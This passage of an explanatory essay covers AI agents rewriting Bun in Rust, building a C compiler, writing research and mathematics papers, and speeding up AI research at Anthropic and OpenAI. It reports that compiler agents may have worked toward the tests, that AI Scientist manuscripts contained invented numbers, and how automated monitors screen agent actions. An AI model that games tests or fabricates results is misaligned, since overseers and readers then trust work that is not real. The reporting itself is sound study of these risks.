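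Copying the old program's behaviour can also be the wrong goal. The agents copied at least one error from the Zig code. One test required Bun to report an error when given a file with 25,000 tables nested inside each other. The Rust version failed the test because it used less memory and could read the file.

### After the merge

Sumner reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5% faster on his benchmarks. After bundling the same project 2,000 times, the Rust version used 609 MB of memory, compared with 6,745 MB for the old version. His team has also fed random input to Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes that people reviewed. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot fully check memory use.

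Claude Code runs on Bun, and since 17 June it has used the Rust version. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of the program. At that time, other users could get the Rust version only as a preview. So Anthropic had put it on millions of devices before Bun fully released it.

There is less independent evidence about the Rust version's quality. The software company Prisma chose it for a new service after testing it on failures it had seen with the old version, but Prisma's testimony appears in Sumner's own post. Willison (2026) called the rewrite "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", but he was judging the method as Sumner describes it. Kelley (2026), who created Zig, which had just lost a prominent user, was more critical in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He recalled that Sumner's haste as a newcomer had led to "mediocre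 outcomes in terms of engineering", which may help explain the old version's bugs but isn't evidence about the new one. Outsiders also couldn't have repeated the experiment for a while. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made the model unavailable when he met Sumner.

### A C compiler written from scratch

Three months before the Bun rewrite, Anthropic had tried something harder, using agents to write a compiler for the C language. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at the company, describes how 16 copies of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. He let the agents choose their own tasks and spent most of his effort on the tests. He thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would "solve the wrong problem".

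He too had an existing program to compare with, the widely used C compiler GCC, which dates from 1987. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all got stuck on the same bug. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile a random few. If the kernel didn't work, the fault was in at least one of those few files, and agents could narrow it down while others worked on different files. The finished compiler built Linux for three kinds of processor, although on x86 it needed GCC for the code that starts the machine. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he tried.

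Other people found problems that those tests had missed. Within hours, someone reported that the "hello world" example in the compiler's instructions failed on a fresh installation. Chips and Cheese, a website about processors, found that the compiler accepted a program with incompatible types that GCC rejects. A test suite of only correct programs wouldn't reveal this.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), one person's comparison of the two compilers, reports that the new compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but that joining them into one program failed. Its version of the database SQLite gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a benchmark that GCC's version finished in 10.3 seconds, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. One query took up nearly all of that time, running for 7,432 seconds compared with 0.047 seconds in GCC's version. The slow version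 was probably doing far more work than it needed to, perhaps because of a bug that didn't affect the answers. *CCC vs GCC* instead attributes the gap to a small delay repeated over about a billion steps, but if every step takes four times as long, the whole query takes only four times as long, and GCC's version can't have gone through a billion steps in 0.047 seconds.

Regehr (2026) found the most serious errors. His research group makes tools that write random C programs to test compilers. In an earlier trial with two of these tools, the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. In one bug, the compiler could treat the negative of an unsigned 32-bit 8 as −8, although in C it wraps around to 4,294,967,288. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix it. After 11 fixes, tests with about 200,000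 new programs from each tool found no further mistranslations.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who started GCC's main rival, LLVM, had seen signs in the design that the agents were working towards the tests, and expected the compiler to do badly outside them. Regehr had also thought that the compiler might be too specialised to repair. But it needed only those 11 fixes in the part of C that Regehr's tools cover, so the damage was less serious than Lattner's reading suggested.

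GCC could have exposed many of these errors earlier, but comparing a new program with an existing one reveals errors only on the inputs someone tries. Carlini used GCC to find faults in how the kernel was compiled, while Regehr's tools tested arithmetic that the kernel and the test suites had apparently not exercised. Bun's agents also had the original code to translate. Lattner believes that Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC from its training data, but nobody could compare those parts with the new files line by line.

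### More code, and how much more software?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

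AI tools probably account for only part of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, so these results are close to a best case. In code begun before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

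Reviewers could not keep up, as the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI tools were reviewing 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

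AI-written code doesn't always get less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 study of 224 organisations, found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and that the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with AI. The gap disappeared when the count was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than its core members did.

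In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affect what reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

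The economists explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's work. If code X and human effort H have equal weight and both start at 1, the output of a single stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times the code and the same human effort, Y rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the limit comes from the model itself.

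Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing overall, but total use of apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, relies mostly on public code and leaves out software that companies write for themselves. Its counts can also fail to show how much a change helps users. Bun's rewrite added a million lines in 6,778 commits and, two months after the merge, had not led to a full release. It offered users few new features but stopped Bun from using up their memory.

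### Who chose, merged and shipped

Sumner decided that Bun's memory bugs justified rewriting it in a new language. He considered C++ and stricter Zig before choosing Rust. The choice of language used to bind a project for years, but the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, concluded from the rewrite that "Rust is expendable" because agents could move Bun to almost any language in a week or two.

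The old program and its tests, which Bun's developers had written before the project began, made up most of the evaluator. The Rust compiler was another part, and Sumner wrote the instructions for the reviewing agents. Copies of Claude produced the candidates by translating files and repairing them. The compiler, the tests and other copies of Claude rejected the bad candidates.

Sumner alone accepted the merge. He read a lot of the code and checked that the reviewers were catching mistakes, but reading every added line at one per second would have taken nearly 12 days without sleep. He based his decision largely on the tests. The company studied by He and colleagues began, late in the study, to let AI tools approve certain pull requests. People there decided which kinds of change could be merged without human approval.

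In a separate decision, Anthropic shipped the new Bun inside Claude Code, whose users received it with an ordinary update. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed".

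## The AI Scientist, with machine-written papers and machine reviewers

The agents that rewrote Bun could run its tests to find out whether they had finished, but there is no such test for a research paper. Other researchers read it and judge whether the question matters, whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the answer is new. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with university researchers in Canada and Britain to try to automate both the research and the judging for machine learning papers. The first version appeared in 2024 and the second in 2025. Several of the system's developers also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

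### From an idea to a reviewed manuscript

Lu, Lu and colleagues describe both versions in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, March 2026). A person had to give the first version a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. A language model proposed changes to the program and rated each idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, it searched a database of scientific papers in up to ten rounds and discarded ideas that were too close to published work. A coding tool then ran up to five experiments in a fixed order, and the model wrote the paper.

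*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), an independent assessment of that version, found that 5 of 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors and that several manuscripts contained invented numbers.

The second version needs only a broad topic. It searches the literature while it forms an idea, writes its own code and works through four stages:

1. It gets a simple version of the experiment running.
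2. It tunes the settings until the results are stable on at least two sets of data.
3. It runs the main experiments.
4. It removes parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter.

In each stage, the software builds a tree of experiments. Each node holds a program, its results and its charts. If the program crashes, or if a model that can read images finds a chart unclear, the software marks the node as buggy. It then picks several nodes to extend at once, repairing the buggy ones and refining the promising ones. The best node at the end of a stage becomes the root of the next tree.

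The AI Scientist runs a search loop, but its evaluator is weaker than AlphaEvolve's or AlphaChip's. A language model looks at the results and charts and decides which experiment is the most promising, without a formula that defines "promising".

An automatic reviewer then scores the finished paper. A language model writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and makes a decision based on all five. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers submitted to another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They compared the results with a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed the same papers.

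| | Second human committee | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that the conference had accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that the conference had rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. Sakana AI concludes from such figures that its reviewer "matches human performance". But the two kinds of error are almost exactly reversed. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and accepts 320, the rate at ICLR in 2025. At these error rates, a second human committee would accept about 154 of the 320 and 116 of the other 680. The automatic reviewer would accept about 266 and 354, nearly doubling the size of the conference. (The comparison is rough, since the two columns come from different conferences and years.)

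Lu and colleagues also report that the AI Scientist writes better papers with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. Both findings rely on scores from this lenient reviewer.

### Three papers at a workshop

A stricter test took place in 2025 at an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which collects disappointing results. The organisers agreed to include three papers by the AI Scientist among 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some papers might be machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance, because researchers had not yet settled how to treat such work.

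People had a larger part in this result than "fully AI-generated" suggests. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they picked three of about 40 ideas the software proposed, ran the whole process several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea, unedited. They wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would. One of the three was accepted, which is not a strong record given this selection and the workshop's 70% acceptance rate.

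The paper tested a way to help a neural network combine familiar parts into new wholes, in this case arithmetic expressions. The method penalised the network when its internal representation changed a lot from one symbol to the next. The penalty didn't help, a result that fit the workshop's theme.

Yamada and colleagues then checked the paper and its code themselves. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so the test set was not properly held out. One caption misdescribed its chart, and another chart contradicted the text about which of two networks did better. The paper also did not cite the 1997 article that introduced the kind of network it used.

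The paper described the penalty so unclearly that a reader could easily think it applied to a different part of the network. Of the two reviewers whose reviews Yamada and colleagues printed, the one who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake. Neither mentioned the overlap, which the developers found only when they examined the code. The developers thought this paper was good enough for the workshop, but that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

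### What the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that acceptance by reviewers is weak evidence of good research. A developer can submit many machine-written papers and announce only the accepted ones. Reviewing is also inconsistent. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that the conference would reject about half of the papers it accepted if it repeated its review process.

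They therefore had the work graded by people who already knew the question well. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded what it wrote. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data going into a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model and additional money for computing.

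The agents handled the engineering better than expected. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed the literature. People fixed one fault in the software that ran them. Nearly all the colleagues surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

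They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called its experiments and choice of methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied, its training set was small, and one of its measures was possibly circular. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, said it was "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work after trying only a few that failed. He also thought the paper added little to earlier work. Both reviewers complained that the writing obscured the important points.

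According to the logs, the persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small artificial tests, and never tried another, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. When other copies of the model criticised the research design in their reviews, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and a paper over the nine-page limit.

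The verdicts warrant caution because the graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and because they had spent months on their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. Two papers is also a very small sample. Still, the agents' own reviewers raised many of the same objections, so hostility to machines can't explain all of them. A second run of the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, used more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

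They found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make a better story. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the experiments failed, but they did not recognize when an experiment was too weak to justify dropping the idea.

### Machines among the reviewers

Language models already help select papers written by people. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large conferences. They estimated how much of each text a model had written by comparing its words with those typical of human and machine writing. They counted a text as machine-assisted if the estimate was over 15%.

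At ICLR in 2025, this applied to 26.65% of the reviews, almost twice the share of the year before, and to 49% of the summaries in which senior reviewers explain the final decision, but to only 3.31% of the papers. Earlier estimates, cited in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), put the machine-written share of review text at major AI conferences between 6.5% and 16.9%. Those estimates count text instead of reviews, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A word count also doesn't show whether a reviewer let the model judge the paper or only used it to tidy the prose.

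When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR papers without human help, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of what people thought of them, so the scores were useless for choosing between papers. People who reviewed with machine assistance did distinguish good papers from bad, though they were more lenient toward weak ones. Their reviews agreed with the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for reviews written without assistance.

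Machine reviewers aren't always lenient, however. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the existing reviews and asked for a final decision, it accepted only 19% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. Models also differ in how much they praise papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people.

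*Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies that found another bias, in which language models favoured well-known authors and elite institutions. Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers are only partly protected, because reviewers can still see the writing style.

### Would a shared taste narrow what gets through?

Several experiments suggest that models favour text written by models. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Laurito and colleagues (2025), in which models choosing between two options consistently preferred the one a model had presented.

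Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, looked for the same bias in a simulated conference. They took 100 real ICLR papers and had a language model write others on the same topics. The simulated reviewers, also language models, accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones. Human judges then compared 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead, and preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%.

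Style seems to account for part of the gap. When a model rephrased 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the pass mark of 6. Subject and tone also mattered. Human papers about bias, risk or the limits of a method tended to score badly, and some never passed, even after five rounds of revision. Real reviewers had given those papers middling scores, and ICLR had accepted one of them.

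The simulation has a serious weakness as a guide to real papers. To save time, the writing model predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. The machine reviewers therefore gave higher marks to papers with made-up results. That is a serious failing in the reviewers, but it may not show how they would score machine-written papers with real data.

If reviewers share a taste, repeated selection could narrow the literature. Suppose half of the submissions are in the machine's style and reviewers accept papers at the simulated rates. That style then makes up 78/(78 + 49), or 61%, of the accepted papers. If authors imitate what gets accepted, the next round of submissions starts at 61%, and the style's share of accepted papers rises to 72%, then to 80% a round later. Critical topics would lose share in the same way if they kept scoring badly. A language model that learns from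 the accepted papers could strengthen the effect. Inside a system like the AI Scientist, this selection could happen before anyone reads a paper, because models also choose which ideas and experiments to pursue.

Such narrowing is an inference from preferences measured in experiments, and nobody in these studies has observed it in a real literature. The evidence from real conferences is weaker than the simulation would suggest. When Sharma and colleagues compared different reviews of the same paper, machine assistance in a review raised the score by about 0.10 points more for machine-assisted papers than for ordinary ones, a difference that could have been chance. Their initial analysis had suggested favouritism, with increases of 0.63 points for machine-assisted papers and 0.25 for ordinary ones.

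They attribute this to machine-assisted reviews being lenient towards weak papers in general, and to more of the machine-assisted papers being weak. Among papers of similar quality, they found no clear favouritism. But some of those groups contained only a few dozen machine-assisted papers, so they could have missed a small preference. Unlike in the simulation, people also had final control over each review.

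### 722 manuscripts in one day

Mathematics should be easier to check than machine learning, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and a typical result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

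Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that anyone who had obtained the claimed result on the Riemann hypothesis would win a Fields Medal, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

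OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification, according to a company representative quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays reporting by Retraction Watch. If checking one manuscript took an expert a week, checking all 722 would take one person nearly 14 years. Mathematicians will have to choose which ones to read, probably starting with the famous problems, so an error in an obscure manuscript could go unnoticed for a long time.

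Formal proof relieves some of this burden. OpenAI published versions of many proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof used for the Kakeya result. Lean catches mistakes such as a sign error that breaks an argument, without anyone having to follow hundreds of pages of algebra. But only about 300 results have a Lean version, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

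Lean also checks only what someone has written in Lean. If the formal statement differs from the original problem, a valid proof may prove the wrong thing. For example, a theorem about "every number with property P" is trivially true if a mistake in the definition of P means no number has it. A mathematician still has to compare the statement and its definitions with the problem, though that usually takes much less time than checking the proof.

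Lean also does not determine whether a result is new. Willison noted that OpenAI had published ten other results that summer, with Lean versions. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Tom's Hardware reported that mathematicians found results in the October manuscripts that others had already proved, and explanations that made no sense.

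Readers can also learn nothing from a checked proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how its author's senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Mathematicians often value a proof for a method they can use elsewhere, and they can take little from a valid proof that nobody understands.

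Willison had pointed out that OpenAI didn't say in its summer release how many problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI improved on this in October by publishing the number of attempts. It also kept the earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public. It had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings and that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the model's name.

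### Who chose the questions and the papers

The workshop's organisers set a theme, and the AI Scientist proposed questions within it. In the other two cases, people stated the problems. The original authors wrote the questions for the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 mathematical problems.

The AI Scientist's developers wrote the instructions that language models used to compare its experiments, and human reviewers provided the outside test. The original authors judged the two papers that Kirgis's agents wrote. For mathematics, people had built Lean long before, but it could check only proofs that had a Lean version.

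Language models produced the candidates in all three cases, including ideas, code and text. They also discarded most of the AI Scientist's experiments. People chose which ideas it would pursue and which manuscripts to submit, and the workshop's reviewers rejected two of the three submitted. OpenAI decided which of its model's results were significant enough to publish.

The workshop paper's makers withdrew it, so it never entered the scientific record. Sakana AI has made the code public, so other people can generate papers with the same method. OpenAI put its manuscripts in a public repository under an open licence, which let anyone copy and build on them while about half of the results were still not fully verified.

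## AI laboratories whose models help build the next models

AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones. AlphaEvolve, for example, shortened Gemini's training by 1%. At Anthropic and OpenAI, coding agents now help with much of the research, including writing code, running experiments and finding faults in training. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when a model can design and build its own successor without people. Both companies say they haven't reached that point.

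Outsiders find it hard to judge how close they are. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies choose what to measure and often have their own models do the rating.

### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into production in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company considers it a low estimate because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says "almost certainly" overstates the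 gain in productivity.

Both figures have risen since. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports on the documents Anthropic filed for its planned share sale. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September, and the average volume of code per engineer that quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic tells investors in the filing that Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development", so the company has a commercial reason to present large numbers.

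Claude can write a large share of the code without engineers writing less. If an engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and wrote a fifth of it, that fifth would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. The 1.6 figure is an upper limit, and one employee reported having written no code for about five months. But some of Claude's code clearly adds to what people would have written. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

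Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These gains depend on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. They are better for comparing one model with another.

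### Can Claude choose the experiments?

In that test, people set the goal and the score in advance. Anthropic tried something more open in April 2026, when it asked a group of agents whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the weak model got 60% of answers right and the strong model got 80%, those results would mean reaching 64.6% and 79.4%.

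The agents devised every experiment themselves, but they worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's or the model's step was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

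These were moments when the person had chosen badly, so Anthropic doesn't call the test a like-for-like comparison. On another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgment is improving on this measure, but the results don't show that it is better than a researcher's. Similarly, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering well but settled on poor methods.

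### What "leads 26%" means

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the main levels:

- At AL0, AI has no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It does large pieces of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.
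- At AL5, AI does everything, with no person involved.

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did not reach AL5 in any of the work measured.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. If Claude overrates its own part in the work, the second copy may well make the same error. People could help check for this by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

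The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in the work. The index counts a task as zero until it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, small improvements would make the index jump without much change in what people did.

Software does most of the supervision of agents' individual actions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to people.

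### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of the models a day at customer prices. Neither figure measures how much useful work the agents did, since an agent can run all night on an idea that fails.

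OpenAI used another AI system to classify whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore finished fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help.

The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August. OpenAI points out that it had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not be the main reason for the increase.

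### Why most of the code isn't most of the work

Suppose a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the project goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the project would go only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already seen one effect of this, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

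The share s is a share of working time, not Claude's share of the code. If researchers used to spend 40% of their time writing code and the rest planning, waiting for and interpreting experiments, writing code ten times faster makes their work as a whole only 1.6 times faster, even if Claude writes every line.

However, the formula treats people's mix of work as fixed. When code becomes easier to produce, they may use more of it to save effort elsewhere, for example by building a tool that makes results easier to read. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, allowed for this kind of change and calculated that eight times as much code implies more than twice as much output per researcher under all the standard economic models he tried. He assumed that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful because Anthropic itself says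 the count favours quantity over quality. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Limited human attention is probably one of the things slowing this work. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply, according to a company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

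### Has progress itself sped up?

Asking employees hasn't settled how much AI increases their output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions. By October, employees in informal polls were guessing that AI let them produce twelve times as much.

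A more direct method is to measure how quickly new models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

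METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but considers that number very uncertain. Employees' twelvefold estimates can be consistent with a doubling because, by the formula above, making 55% of the work twelve times faster would double the overall pace.

Anthropic's estimates had been lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The evidence for a doubling therefore depends partly on models that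 the public can't test.

METR's estimate also depends on the index. METR warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an account on a little-known website, adds that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

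Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. METR's assessment is still much better evidence than a staff poll because outsiders chose the analysis and saw the data, though readers have to trust their judgment.

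The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's central estimate supports her, but its range is too wide to show whether she is right.

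### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

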